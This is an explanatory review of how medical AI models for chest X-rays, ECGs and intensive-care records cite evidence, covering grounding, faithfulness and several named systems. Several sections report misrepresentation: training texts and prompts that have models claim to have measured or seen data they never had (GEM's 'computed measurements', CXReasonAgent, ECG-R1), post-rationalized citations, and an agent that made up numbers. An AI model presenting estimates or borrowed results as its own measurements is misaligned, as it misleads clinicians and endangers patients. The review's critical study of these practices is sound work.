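# Checking whether medical AI models cite the evidence behind their findings in images and time series

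## What it means for a model to cite its evidence

A medical AI model cites its evidence when it presents a specific part of a patient's data as the basis for a finding. A finding is one checkable statement about an image or a signal, such as "left pleural effusion", which means fluid between the left lung and the chest wall. A doctor can then look at the cited evidence, which might be a rectangle on an X-ray, a stretch of a heart tracing or a blood result with the hour of the measurement.

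Two kinds of model produce such citations. Vision-language models take images and text and produce text. Time-series language models do the same with recorded signals or sequences of measurements instead of images. Both are prone to hallucination, meaning they make statements about the input that it does not support, and researchers hope citations will make these errors easier to catch. Researchers usually use the term "grounding" for tying a statement to a place or value in the input.

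### Three kinds of patient data

The simplest task for a model reading a chest X-ray is to give one answer for the whole image, such as whether it shows an effusion. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, an overview from 2026, separates this from localisation, where the model must also draw a bounding box around the abnormality. On an image 1,024 pixels wide and high, a model might report a left pleural effusion with a box that runs from 620 to 900 across and from 690 to 930 down. This box is in the lower right of the image, which is the patient's left because radiologists view the image as if they were facing the patient. The location is plausible because the fluid gathers at the bottom of the lung when someone is sitting or standing. To check whether it is correct, researchers need reference evidence, the region that experts marked as the correct basis of the finding. One public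 collection, VinDr-CXR, has 18,000 chest X-rays with boxes for 22 kinds of abnormality.

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the arms, legs and chest. The standard ECG has twelve leads, where a lead means a view of the heart, not a wire. Six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) view the heart in the vertical plane, and six chest leads (V1 to V6) view it in the horizontal plane. Each normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of waves. The P wave, a small bump, appears as the upper chambers activate. The sharp QRS complex follows as the lower chambers activate, and the broader T wave appears as they recover.

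The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. Pastore, Samesima and Pereira-Filho (2016), in *III SBC Guidelines on the Analysis and Issuance of Electrocardiographic Reports*, put its normal length at 120 to 200 milliseconds. They diagnose first-degree atrioventricular block when the interval exceeds 200 milliseconds in an adult with a heart rate between 60 and 90 beats per minute. In this condition, the impulse still reaches the lower chambers of the heart, but late.

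For an ECG, the cited evidence is a segment, defined by a lead, a start time and an end time. A model that reports a prolonged PR interval might cite lead II from 3.12 to 3.36 seconds. This citation is more informative than a box because anyone can subtract the two times, get 240 milliseconds and compare that with the limit for a normal PR interval, provided that the segment starts at the P wave and ends at the QRS complex. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (2026) tests for this kind of citation by opening with a question, such as whether the ECG suggests first-degree block, and later requiring the model to locate its findings in the signal.

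*CLIR-Bench* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 6,600 questions about 500 intensive-care stays, treats each patient record as a list of entries rather than a picture or a continuous trace. Each entry has a timestamp, a variable, a value and sometimes a note on treatment. The entries are unevenly spaced in time. Heart rate may appear every few minutes, but lactate, a blood marker that often rises when tissues run short of oxygen, may appear only a few times in many hours. When the data are laid out as a grid of variables and times, about 20% of the cells for vital signs and about 90% of those for laboratory tests are empty.

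A model that reports raised lactate can cite one entry: lactate, 4.1 mmol/L, hour 14.5. Other findings need more evidence. One question in CLIR-Bench asks for the diastolic blood pressure nearest to the moment when systolic pressure was lowest. The answer is a single entry, but confirming it requires checking every systolic reading. Another question asks whether the available readings are enough to determine if the heart rate went above 126.9 in the first six hours. They are, according to the correct option, with three of the nine usable readings above the threshold and 22 readings missing. So the evidence for a finding can include many more readings than the one a model would naturally point to, as well as gaps in the data.

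### Truth, support and reliance

The invented report of a left pleural effusion, with its box, can be checked for three things: truth (whether there is fluid on the left), support (whether the boxed region shows it) and reliance (whether the contents of that region influenced the model's answer). A report can pass one check and fail another more easily than one might expect. Many papers call reliance "faithfulness". Most authors use "grounding" to mean support, and good grounding does not by itself establish reliance.

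Three yes-or-no questions would give eight combinations, but two are impossible because no box can show fluid on the left when there is none.

| Fluid on the left? | Box shows it? | Box influenced the answer? | How this could come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model detects the fluid and boxes it |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model guesses from other signs, then boxes the usual place |
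| Yes | No | Yes | The box holds a chest drain, and the drain prompted the answer |
| Yes | No | No | The model detects the fluid but boxes the heart |
| No | No | Yes | The model mistakes a raised diaphragm for fluid and boxes it |
| No | No | No | The model guesses from typical cases and boxes a healthy lung base |

The citation is useful in the case of the raised diaphragm, because anyone who can read the film will see the mistake. A box on the heart is harmful when the finding is true, because the doctor will see no fluid there and may reject a correct diagnosis. In the case of the chest drain, the box accurately shows what the model relied on, but the drain is a bad clue. Doctors put drains in after they have found the fluid (or air), so a model that depends on drains will do worst on patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

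In the remaining case, the finding is true and the box is correct, but the model never used the evidence inside the box. Suppose the film shows an enlarged heart, which often accompanies effusions, and the question is about fluid on the left. The model's prior (what it can guess without reading the relevant part of this patient's data) already favours "yes". Effusions pool in about the same corner in most upright patients, so a model that has learned the usual position can also place a good box there, and nothing in the output looks wrong.

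*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in systems that retrieve text documents and cite them. Suppose a language model states that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that sentence. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then matched it to a document that agreed, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The output is identical either way. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. That figure is for text retrieval and can't be applied to X-rays, but the reasoning can. The paper's definition of a faithful citation also requires the document to support the statement. Under that definition, citing the chest drain would not be faithful, because the model relies on the drain but the drain does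 not support the finding.

If the fluid is there and the box is on it, how the model placed the box probably matters little for that patient, because the doctor can see the fluid and the treatment is the same. But the next patient may have an enlarged heart and a clear lung base, and a model that guesses will put the same box in the same corner. By then the doctor may have seen twenty good boxes in a row and stopped checking.

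Reliance is causal, so researchers test it by removing the cited part of the input and checking whether the model's answer changes. ERASER, a benchmark for text models, applies this test to passages of text.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations is older than medical vision-language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. They give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They argue that the worst case may be a convincing explanation that played no part in the prediction, because the judge mistakes it for the model's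 reasoning, with legal consequences.

They conclude from this that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. They also rule out using expert labels, because these record what the model should have used. On an X-ray, a model's box that overlaps almost perfectly with a radiologist's box is therefore good evidence of support but rather little evidence of reliance. If the fluid lies in an unusual place and the box marks it there, there is perhaps some evidence of reliance, because the location must have come from the image. The diagnosis could still have come from somewhere else in the same image.

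Better performance by the people who use a system also doesn't prove that the model relied on the evidence it cites. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text model whose explanations highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights, because the sensible-looking ones coincide with right answers, but the highlights don't reflect how the model decides. A trial in which doctors read X-rays more accurately with the model's boxes than without them would be useful, but for the same reason it wouldn't establish whether the model relied on the boxed regions.

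Plausibility is not quite support, either. A box can persuade a tired reader and still contain no fluid.

Jacovi and Goldberg asked for faithfulness to be judged by degree rather than as yes or no, because any explanation simplifies and some input will always expose a mismatch. The degree might differ between models, tasks and kinds of input. Nobody has settled how to measure it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that keeps the same distinction, treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

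### Stated citations and saliency maps

Before models could output a box along with a finding, the common way to estimate which parts of an image affected a model's answer was a saliency map, a heat map computed after the model has answered. Grad-CAM, one of the best known methods, works on convolutional networks, which turn an image into layers of feature maps. It takes the score for, say, pleural effusion, calculates how strongly each feature map in the last convolutional layer affects that score, and adds the maps together, weighted by those strengths. The sum, stretched over the X-ray, appears as a coarse patch of colour. The method works without retraining the network or ever having trained it on expert-drawn boxes, which made it attractive in medicine, where expert outlines are slow and expensive to collect.

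A model generates a stated citation as part of its output, just as it generates the words of the report, and may base it on the image or on patterns learned in training. A saliency map is computed from the network's internal calculations, so it is better evidence of what the model relied on, though the method may summarise those calculations badly. However, the map doesn't state a finding; it can highlight the left lung base, for example, without indicating that the area shows fluid.

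According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta compared how well seven saliency methods and radiologists located ten conditions on X-rays. The study, known as CheXlocalize after its dataset, was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others outlined the same X-rays to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but averaged over the ten conditions, it fell 24% below the human benchmark on overlap. It fell 29% below on a looser test of whether the hottest point of the map lay inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM did worst on small abnormalities and complicated shapes, but its overlap was better than the radiologists' on consolidation and atelectasis (lung tissue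 that has filled up or collapsed).

The network scored 0.969, where 1 is perfect, at recognising support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but the overlap between its maps and the reference outlines averaged only 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study's results cannot establish whether the network used something other than the devices, or used the devices and Grad-CAM mapped them badly.

All this concerns an earlier generation of image classifiers and doesn't measure what a current vision-language model can point to. Researchers still use the outlines. In 2026, *MedicalPatchNet* used them to compare a network designed to be explainable patch by patch with a conventional network and three kinds of saliency map.

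### What answer accuracy leaves open

Researchers usually score medical models on accuracy, the share of questions they answer correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure whether a model based its answers on the evidence. If 70 of 100 X-rays in a test set show an effusion, a program that always answers "effusion" scores 70% without examining any of them. Real models are subtler, but they can also guess correctly from the question or from typical cases. Nie and colleagues raise this concern about intensive-care records, where a model may have used the patient's measurements or relied on general clinical knowledge. They warn that an answer without the right evidence behind it may be unreliable even when it is correct.

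A written rationale doesn't guarantee that a model has cited real evidence, because the rationale can agree with the model's answer and still misdescribe the data. *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) audited the reasoning of two systems, TimeOmni-1 and TimeOmni-VL, on general rather than medical data. The input supported only about half of the systems' claims about it (49.4% and 50.1%). TimeOmni-VL's rationales agreed with its final answers 92.2% of the time, but only 11.2% of them passed a strict check of their facts against the data. Both are specialised systems built on fairly small models, so these figures don't indicate how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

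Such drift is harder to notice in medicine. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, point out that subtle, plausible errors can influence diagnosis and treatment, and that patients often lack the knowledge to catch them. For models that read medical signals, Han, Beyan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models in medical time series analysis*, want evaluations to cover physiological grounding as well as accuracy. An accuracy score can also miss details that treatment depends on. If the question is only whether the patient has a pleural effusion, a model that correctly answers "yes" but boxes the wrong lung gets full marks, even though a doctor needs to know which side to drain.

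## How models are built to point to image regions

There are two main ways to build a model that cites image regions. A vision-language model can write a region's coordinates into its report along with the words, or a language model can call separate programs that measure the image and report the results. A vision-language model may cite a region without having used what is inside it, whereas a measuring program computes its conclusion from the measurement it shows, so the main worry is whether that measurement is right.

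### Writing boxes into the report

As far as its developers knew, Microsoft's MAIRA-2 was the first model to both write the full findings section of a chest X-ray report and mark each finding on the image. The *MAIRA-2* paper (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) defines a grounded report as a list of sentences, each describing at most one observation and paired with zero or more boxes on the image.

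MAIRA-2 requires only the current frontal X-ray. It can also take a side view, an earlier frontal X-ray with its report, and three short texts giving the reason for the examination, the technique and any earlier studies used for comparison. Radiologists use this context too, but it strengthens the model's prior. For example, an earlier report of a left effusion is a good reason to expect one today, whatever the current X-ray shows.

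An image encoder called Rad-DINO divides each 518 by 518 pixel image into a 37 by 37 grid of patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, called a visual token. This gives 1,369 visual tokens per image. Bannur and colleagues kept the encoder frozen, so training on reports did not change it. A small four-layer network, the adapter, converts the visual tokens into the form in which a language model receives words. Vicuna 7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, then takes the visual tokens and the text together and writes the report one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

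The model also needs tokens for locations. Bannur and colleagues divide the image into a 100 by 100 grid and add 200 tokens, one for each horizontal position and one for each vertical position. Four tokens define a box by giving its left, top, right and bottom edges, in that order. On the 1,024-pixel X-ray in the earlier example, one grid step covers about ten pixels, so the box around the left pleural effusion would become horizontal 61, vertical 67, horizontal 88, vertical 91. For this finding, the model outputs an opening marker for the finding, the sentence, an opening marker for the box, the four coordinates and two closing markers. A finding on both sides can have two boxes in a row, and a sentence about a normal heart has none.

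The model writes the sentence before its box. Because a language model chooses each token based on its input and what it has already written, the coordinates depend on the words "left pleural effusion", but those words can't depend on the coordinates. The box may well mark the area that led to the finding, since the words and the coordinates draw on the same visual tokens, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

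MAIRA-2 learned mostly from reports without boxes. Of its 510,848 training examples, 72,226 (14%) were grounded reports and another 817 paired a single phrase with its boxes. The rest were ordinary reports, which hospitals produce routinely. About 96% of the grounded reports came from a private collection of US hospital data, so outside researchers can't repeat the training. Annotators of that collection followed two sets of guidelines. According to the appendix of *MAIRA-2*, one set led to fewer but larger boxes per finding, especially for findings on both sides of the chest. The model therefore learned two conventions for how much a box should enclose.

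### Later designs

Several models from 2025 and 2026 still write boxes into the text but change the training or the task. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a training stage that rewards a model's better attempts. *CURE* (Messina, Villa and colleagues, 2026) adapts the training curriculum to the model's errors, because existing models often match findings to the wrong visual evidence. *GRCD* (2026) compares two X-rays taken at different times and reports the changes.

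A separate model can also draw the boxes. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson, 2025) presents MedGrounder, which takes an X-ray and one sentence from a finished report and returns zero, one or several boxes, each with a confidence score. It works with any report generator without retraining it. This is convenient for a doctor checking a report, but the boxes aren't evidence that the generator relied on those regions, because the report was complete before MedGrounder ran.

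*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) describes a model that puts each box before the sentence it belongs to. This looks more like inspecting before concluding, but the reasoning in the training text was written before the boxes were added. A language model received the finished reasoning and a list of anatomical boxes, with instructions to insert each relevant box just before the sentence about that region and leave the wording unchanged. A model trained on this text might still learn to use the box when it writes the sentence, since the coordinates come first, but the order of the output alone can't show whether it does.

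*Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes RadCarve, a model with two parts. A planner selects sets of anatomical regions from the image, such as the lower zones of both lungs. A generator then writes a separate text for each set, using the features of those regions. One reason to keep the texts separate is that a model writing a continuous report can rely on its own earlier sentences rather than the image. The paper cites an experiment by Cheng and Subramanian in which the advantage of a real image over a blank one shrank as the model received more of the preceding report.

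Some direct evidence suggests that RadCarve relies on the regions it points to. Yang and colleagues took 86,011 texts that each belonged to several regions, and either removed the regions one at a time or replaced them with the same number of other regions from the same image. In nearly all cases, the correct text became less likely. However, the generator isn't limited to information from those regions, because it also receives a summary from the planner, which has access to the whole image. The planner also makes many mistakes. RadCarve's F1 score for recovering the right texts with the right regions was 0.451, against 0.185 for an older model, RGRG. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and surplus items. RadCarve's regions are standard anatomical zones, which are coarser than a box drawn around the abnormality.

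### Calling measuring tools

*CXReasonAgent* (Lee, Yoon and Choi, 2026) answers questions about a chest X-ray in conversation without giving its language model the image. The model receives only the questions, the earlier conversation and the output of CheXStruct, a measuring program.

When a user asks whether the heart is enlarged, the language model matches the question to one of twelve tasks, then decides whether the user wants a measurement or a picture. CheXStruct outlines the heart and lungs and divides the greatest width of the heart by the width of the lungs. In one example dialogue, the heart is 1,320 pixels wide and the lungs 2,400, a ratio of 0.55. The program returns "normal" below 0.50 and "enlarged" at 0.55 or above. Between the two, the answer depends on the direction of the X-ray beam, because the heart looks larger when the beam enters from the front. The language model then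 writes a reply with the measurement, the rule and the conclusion. If the user asks to see the evidence, the system shows the X-ray with a red line across the heart and a blue line across the lungs.

Six of the twelve tasks concern the heart, the aorta and the space between the lungs, and two concern the windpipe and its branches. The other four check the quality of the image, for example by counting ribs to see whether the patient had breathed in far enough. None of the twelve covers pleural effusion or pneumonia. When Lee and colleagues asked the agent 100 unsupported questions, it declined each time to give the requested conclusion.

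As long as the language model repeats the tool's result, this design gives a strong form of reliance, because the cited measurement determines the conclusion. But Lee and colleagues instruct the language model to write as if it had reviewed the film and taken the measurements itself, and forbid it to mention that anything was provided. A doctor who reads "I count 9 right posterior ribs" therefore sees the evidence but is wrongly told that the language model did the counting.

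Lee and colleagues tested the agent on 1,946 dialogues, averaging about eleven turns each, which they built from 504 X-rays. Their main score, which they call faithfulness, is the share of replies that agree with the reference evidence, so it doesn't measure reliance in the sense used here. The agent scored 99.7% with Gemini-3-Flash as its language model and 94.7% with Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. When vision-language models had to read the X-rays themselves, Gemini-3-Flash scored 43.1%, Pixtral-Large 57.9% and MedGemma 27B 53.9%.

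These scores are weaker evidence of skill at reading X-rays than they seem, because the reference evidence came from CheXStruct, the program the agent calls. The agent therefore had access to the answer key, and its rivals did not. Lee and colleagues did this on purpose, to test whether the agent chooses the right evidence and passes it on correctly. Fixed sentence templates, filled with the correct tool output and without any language model, scored 100% on a sample of 100 dialogues, which shows how much the score rewards copying. The templates did worse at answering everything the user had asked. The answer key seems reliable, since a manual review found reliable evidence in 1,198 of 1,200 cases, but those are the cases used to build the dialogues. The comparison also doesn't test the strongest models of late 2026 as image readers. GPT-6 Astra served only as a second judge of the replies,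 and it gave a lower score for one small model, rating the agent with Qwen3-8B at 91.7% instead of 97.5%.

The agent still makes errors. In one case Gemini-3-Flash fetched a picture when the user had asked for a measurement, and then made up the numbers. In another, Qwen3-8B had evidence about the heart when the question was about the mediastinum (the space between the lungs). It detected the mismatch but answered anyway, using unsupported thresholds. Lee and colleagues also admit that the agent may pass on incorrect evidence from its tools, and that nobody has established whether it can detect such errors. If CheXStruct traces the edge of the heart badly, the agent will report the wrong ratio, and the red line on the overlay will be wrong too. A doctor who asks for the overlay could see that the line misses the edge of the heart, but couldn't detect the error from the ratio alone.

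### Where the reference regions come from

Most of these models need examples of findings matched to regions, and the best examples come from radiologists. *PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,555 chest X-ray studies from a Spanish hospital, 3,099 of them abnormal. GPT-4 split the original reports into sentences with one finding each and translated them into English. This produced 7,037 positive sentences, which describe something present, and 3,422 negative ones, which describe something absent.

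Fourteen radiologists, nine senior and five junior, checked the abnormal studies and drew the boxes. Two of them worked independently on each positive finding and could see the sentence describing it. They drew tight boxes wherever the finding was visible, but left out diffuse findings that would have filled more than half of the image. The dataset contains up to two sets of boxes per finding, and the official set is chosen by rules applied in order. A set with any boxes takes priority over an empty one, then a set that lies mostly inside the other, then a set drawn by a senior radiologist. In 7% of cases, none of these rules settled the choice, so it was made at random.

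For the 5,242 findings with boxes from two radiologists, the median intersection over union (IoU) was 0.530. IoU is the area the two sets of boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it runs from 0 to 1. Two boxes of equal size with an IoU of 0.53 would share about 69% of their area. Some of the disagreement comes from drawing style, because radiologists sometimes marked scattered abnormalities with many small boxes and sometimes with one large one. A model whose boxes differ this much from the official ones may be no worse than a second radiologist. The boxes record where radiologists located a finding that the report had already named, which may differ from what first drew the attention of the original reader of the image.

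Boxes like these are expensive. *MedGround* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from MedGrounder, starts instead from segmentation masks, in which experts have already marked every pixel of a structure or abnormality. These masks are precise but usually have only a crude label, such as "lesion". MedGround converts each mask into a box and calculates its size, shape and position. A vision-language model then writes a phrase describing the boxed target's appearance and location. MedGround takes the location from the experts' masks and uses the model for the wording, on the premise that current models write better than they localise.

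The model can still write a wrong or ambiguous phrase, and three filters follow:

- A format check removes incomplete output and invalid coordinates.
- Rules compare the words with the mask, so that "large" must match the measured area and "upper left" the measured position.
- Another vision-language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, examines the image with the box and judges whether the phrase fits that region and no other.

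The first two filters together removed about 2% of the training examples. After the third, 80.9% remained overall, but some microscopy collections kept only about half, because many cells look alike and a phrase may fit several of them. The final collection has 35,480 phrase-and-region pairs. Three trained annotators reviewed the test portion, and at least two of them accepted 78% of the pairs. The experiments used the training portion without such a review, so perhaps a fifth of it is faulty.

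Training on it helped anyway. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model from 2025, improved from 21.0% to 81.0% at locating targets in fetal ultrasound and from 11.1% to 30.1% on lung CT scans. Some of the gain could come from general practice at drawing boxes, so Zhang and colleagues also trained models on the same boxes with only the crude labels. They then asked about two targets in the same image and gave credit only if the model found both. On CT scans, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 5.8% after training with the labels and 18.0% after training with the descriptive phrases. The model seems to learn something extra from the phrases, though it still failed most of the time. Some results hardly changed or got slightly worse, mostly on microscope images of cells and bacteria.

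The training images include no chest X-rays, but the trained models also improved on a separate chest X-ray collection. In the third filter, Gemini-2.5-Pro sometimes confused the patient's left with the left of the image on X-rays and rejected correct pairs. When Zhang and colleagues told it how radiologists view films, the share of pairs it accepted rose from 88.95% to 97.22%.

### Evidence for an absent finding

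A radiologist can draw a box around a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. But the evidence for "no pneumothorax" is the normal appearance of the edges of both lungs along their whole length, and no spot supports the statement more than any other. The intensive-care question about the lowest systolic pressure is similar, because the answer depends on every reading.

Sentences that say a finding is absent usually get no box. Bannur and colleagues follow this convention for MAIRA-2, as do Coelho de Castro and colleagues for PadChest-GR. But a missing box can then mean several things. In PadChest-GR, 11.7% of the positive findings also have no box, often because they are diffuse. These work out to about one in five of all the sentences without a box. And when a model writes "no pneumothorax" without a box, the output is the same whether it examined the lung edges or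 repeated a phrase that appears in thousands of reports. If the statement is false, the doctor has no cited region to check. Models can't learn much about specific negatives from PadChest-GR, because most of its reports that contain a negative sentence have just one, typically "no other significant findings".

The alternative is to mark everywhere the abnormality could have been. Chest ImaGenome, a large collection in which software links report sentences to anatomical regions, does something like this. For one sentence that rules out effusion, pneumothorax and pulmonary edema, it has six boxes covering both lungs, the areas where vessels enter them and the lower outer corners of the chest. These boxes could show a doctor where to check, but they cover so much of the film that they hardly narrow the search. For MedGrounder, Zhang and colleagues removed all boxes from negative and normal sentences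 and redundant boxes from the rest, which cut the total from 2.4 million to about 427,000.

The cleaning left at least one visible finding without a box. One sentence reported no definite acute disease but added that early pneumonia was hard to exclude because of extensive chronic changes at both lung bases. The cleaning removed all six of the sentence's boxes, although the chronic changes are visible and have a definite location.

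Measurements avoid the problem for some findings. CXReasonAgent can support "the heart is not enlarged" with a ratio of 0.42, because enlargement is defined by a threshold and the ratio falls below it. This works for sizes and angles, but none of its twelve tasks provides a comparable number for a pneumothorax.

### Whether boxes improve the reports

Boxes might also make reports more accurate by forcing a model to attend to the right places, but the evidence is mixed. When Yang and colleagues compared MAIRA-2's two modes, the one with boxes did worse at naming the right conditions (an F1 of 0.461, against 0.526 without boxes) but better on a measure of factual similarity. The comparison is imperfect because MAIRA-2 was trained on ordinary reports, but no grounded ones, from the hospital collection that provided the test images.

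Aas-Alas, Albiol and Paredes (2026), in *Does Grounding Improve Radiology Report Generation?*, tested the question more directly on PadChest-GR. They used a lightweight network to connect an image encoder to GPT-2, a small, old language model, and gave the combined model boxes around anatomical regions and abnormalities. They compared several ways of supplying the location, including a task in which the model describes a specific region. Supplying the full image together with a mask of the marked regions produced the largest gains, both on measures of wording and on two measures of clinical content, CheXbert F1 and RadGraph F1. Partial or noisy boxes also helped.

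This design gives the model the location as input, whereas MAIRA-2 has to output it. A mask over an abnormality shows both that there is something to report and where it is. The gains are therefore good evidence that a model writes better reports when it is given the abnormality's location, but weaker evidence that learning to draw boxes would improve the reports of a model that starts from the X-ray alone.

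## How models are built to cite signal segments and measured values

Most models that interpret heart tracings (ECGs) cite measured values in words, such as "PR interval 240 ms", rather than a segment with a start and an end. The ECG models below generate these values themselves, although the values look like the output of a measuring program. Their developers used measuring programs only to prepare the training texts. In CXReasonAgent, by contrast, CheXStruct measures the X-ray when the user asks.

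### Getting a signal into a language model

Like an image, a recording has to be converted into tokens before a language model can process it. *Adaptive Time Series Reasoning via Segment Selection* (Messica, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of doing this: writing the values as text, drawing them as a plot, and passing them through a learned encoder.

Text can keep every value exact, but it takes up a lot of space. At 256 samples per second, ten seconds of a twelve-lead ECG come to 30,720 numbers, each needing at least one token. Dropping or rounding values saves space but may blur the shortest waves. A model can also fail to see the pattern in a list of numbers. Messica and colleagues gave GPT-5 (2025) questions such as which of four descriptions fits a series. It answered 29.5% correctly, when guessing would give 25%. Adding summary statistics of the same numbers raised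 its score to 63.5%, so the model had failed to extract information that the numbers contained. On a set of ECG questions where guessing gives 50%, the statistics barely helped, raising the score from 52.0% to 54.0%. Newer models may well do better on both.

A plot preserves the wave shapes and lead arrangement that cardiologists see on an ECG, but its pixels limit the precision of any measurement. If ten seconds take up 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers 10 milliseconds, and a PR interval of 210 milliseconds is one pixel longer than the normal limit. Plots have the advantage that general models have probably seen many of them in training. On questions about brain recordings made during sleep, a plot-reading model called TimeMaster scored 72.6%, while Messica and colleagues' system, ARTIST, scored 36.6% with a signal encoder. When they rebuilt ARTIST to read plots, it scored higher than TimeMaster.

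A signal encoder is a network that compresses each stretch of the recording into a token. The encoder in *CAMEL* (Velingker, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) turns each second of each lead, 256 samples, into 64 numbers and then into one token. Ten seconds of twelve leads take only 120 tokens, which lets CAMEL read recordings far longer than the usual ten seconds. But the language model can't recover any detail the encoder drops. Velingker and colleagues acknowledge that the one-second cuts may split a QRS complex or miss subtle changes in shape. The prolonged PR interval in the earlier example, from 3.12 to 3.36 seconds, would fall within one token, but the same interval starting at 3.90 seconds would be split across two.

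### GEM and its "computed measurements"

*GEM* (Lan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that receives each ECG twice, as a signal and as a plot. Each version has its own frozen encoder. As in MAIRA-2, small networks pass the encoders' outputs to a language model with about seven billion parameters, which writes the interpretation.

To make training explanations, Lan and colleagues ran FeatureDB, a program with no trainable parts, on each signal. It records 14 features for every heartbeat in every lead, including the PR interval, the QRS duration and the height of the T wave, so a 12-lead recording with ten beats yields 1,680 entries. They then gave GPT-4o these measurements, the existing ECG report and advice on each lead, such as checking the PR interval in lead II for delayed conduction, and had it write an explanation of up to 300 words. They trained GEM on about 30,000 of these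 explanations, together with about 1.16 million conversations from an earlier ECG model, PULSE.

GEM's developers instructed GPT-4o to describe the measurements as its own and never to reveal that it had seen a report. Lee and colleagues gave CXReasonAgent a similar instruction, but its replies repeat a real measurement. In both training and use, GEM receives the signal, the plot and a question, but not FeatureDB's output, and it is trained to produce GPT-4o's text in response. As a result, GEM's published interpretations open with a reference to "the provided ECG image and computed measurements", although no measurements have been computed or given to it.

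GEM could learn to write "QRS duration 134 ms" by estimating the duration from the signal or by picking a number that often accompanies the diagnosis it predicts. Both methods make it more likely to produce the training text, and the training doesn't separately check the number. Learning to say that a value was computed is easier than learning the value, because the wording hardly varies from one text to the next.

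In one published case of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, GEM gives a heart rate of 121 beats per minute, while GPT-4o, which was given the measurements, wrote 132. In another case, GEM gives 102 and GPT-4o 107. GEM's figures are close enough that it probably gets some information from the signal, but they are estimates, and a doctor reading them would take them for measurements.

Lan and colleagues also told GPT-4o to trust the report whenever a measurement looked abnormal and the report didn't mention it. This protects the texts from FeatureDB's errors, but it can also lead GPT-4o to state that a problem is absent only because the report doesn't mention it. For the second of those patients, the report reads only "Atrial fibrillation". GPT-4o's text adds that the other deviations did not indicate ischemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle), and GEM's interpretation also rules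 it out. A cardiologist who reviewed the case suspected ischemia in the chest leads.

### ECG-R1 and its protocol

*ECG-R1* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises GEM's training texts for depending too much on what GPT-4o had already learned about ECGs. The paper describes texts that contain basic medical errors, skip whole parts of the analysis, or imitate the report's labels without identifying anything else. Two of GEM's developers also worked on ECG-R1.

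Their remedy is a protocol adapted from a textbook chapter on how to read an ECG. It has five phases:

1. technical quality, rate and rhythm
2. conduction, the heart's electrical axis and the intervals
3. enlarged chambers and voltage
4. ischemia, infarction and conditions that resemble them
5. electrolytes and the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave

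In a sixth step, the writer draws the conclusion. The protocol sets numerical limits, such as a maximum of 440 milliseconds for a normal QTc (the QT interval corrected for heart rate), and requires the writer to rule out alternative diagnoses explicitly.

DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a language model, wrote 30,000 training texts from this protocol, FeatureDB's measurements and the original reports. It had no image of the ECG, but Jin and colleagues told it to assume it had one and never to mention that it didn't. The effects show in ECG-R1's output, where three of the four interpretations in the paper's case studies begin with the same sentence, which praises the technical quality and the "stable baseline". None of FeatureDB's 14 features describes the baseline. DeepSeek had to acknowledge artifacts only when the report carried a quality warning, so in the training texts a "stable baseline" may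 mean only that the report had no such warning.

Like GEM, ECG-R1 takes both the ECG signal and its plot. Jin and colleagues withheld one or the other in half of the training examples. A version trained without this step had a diagnostic accuracy of 82.0% with both inputs but 36.8% with the signal alone. With the step, the figures were 80.3% and 77.9%. The version trained without it seems to have depended heavily on the plot, although part of the drop may be because it was never trained on the signal alone. A model with access to the exact signal may therefore still take its intervals from the plot's pixels.

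### Rewarding evidence by matching phrases

Jin and colleagues first trained ECG-R1 to imitate the texts, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns to favor those that earn more reward. They added a reward for evidence because rewarding only a correct diagnosis would leave the reasoning unchecked.

DeepSeek first goes through each reference text and copies out "key diagnostic evidence", up to three short phrases per step. The paper's main text limits a phrase to six words, while the instructions to DeepSeek require fewer than four. The phrases must match the source word for word and bear on the diagnosis. Each of the six steps in ECG-R1's answer then gets a score:

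step score = phrases found in that step of the answer ÷ phrases listed for that step

The evidence reward is the average of the six scores. The total reward adds one point for including a reasoning section and up to one point for the diagnosis, so evidence counts for up to one of three possible points. Jin and colleagues score the diagnosis like IoU, but with labels instead of areas, dividing the number of labels shared by both lists by the number of different labels across the two. A phrase counts as found if the same text appears in the step, after minor clean-up such as ignoring capitals.

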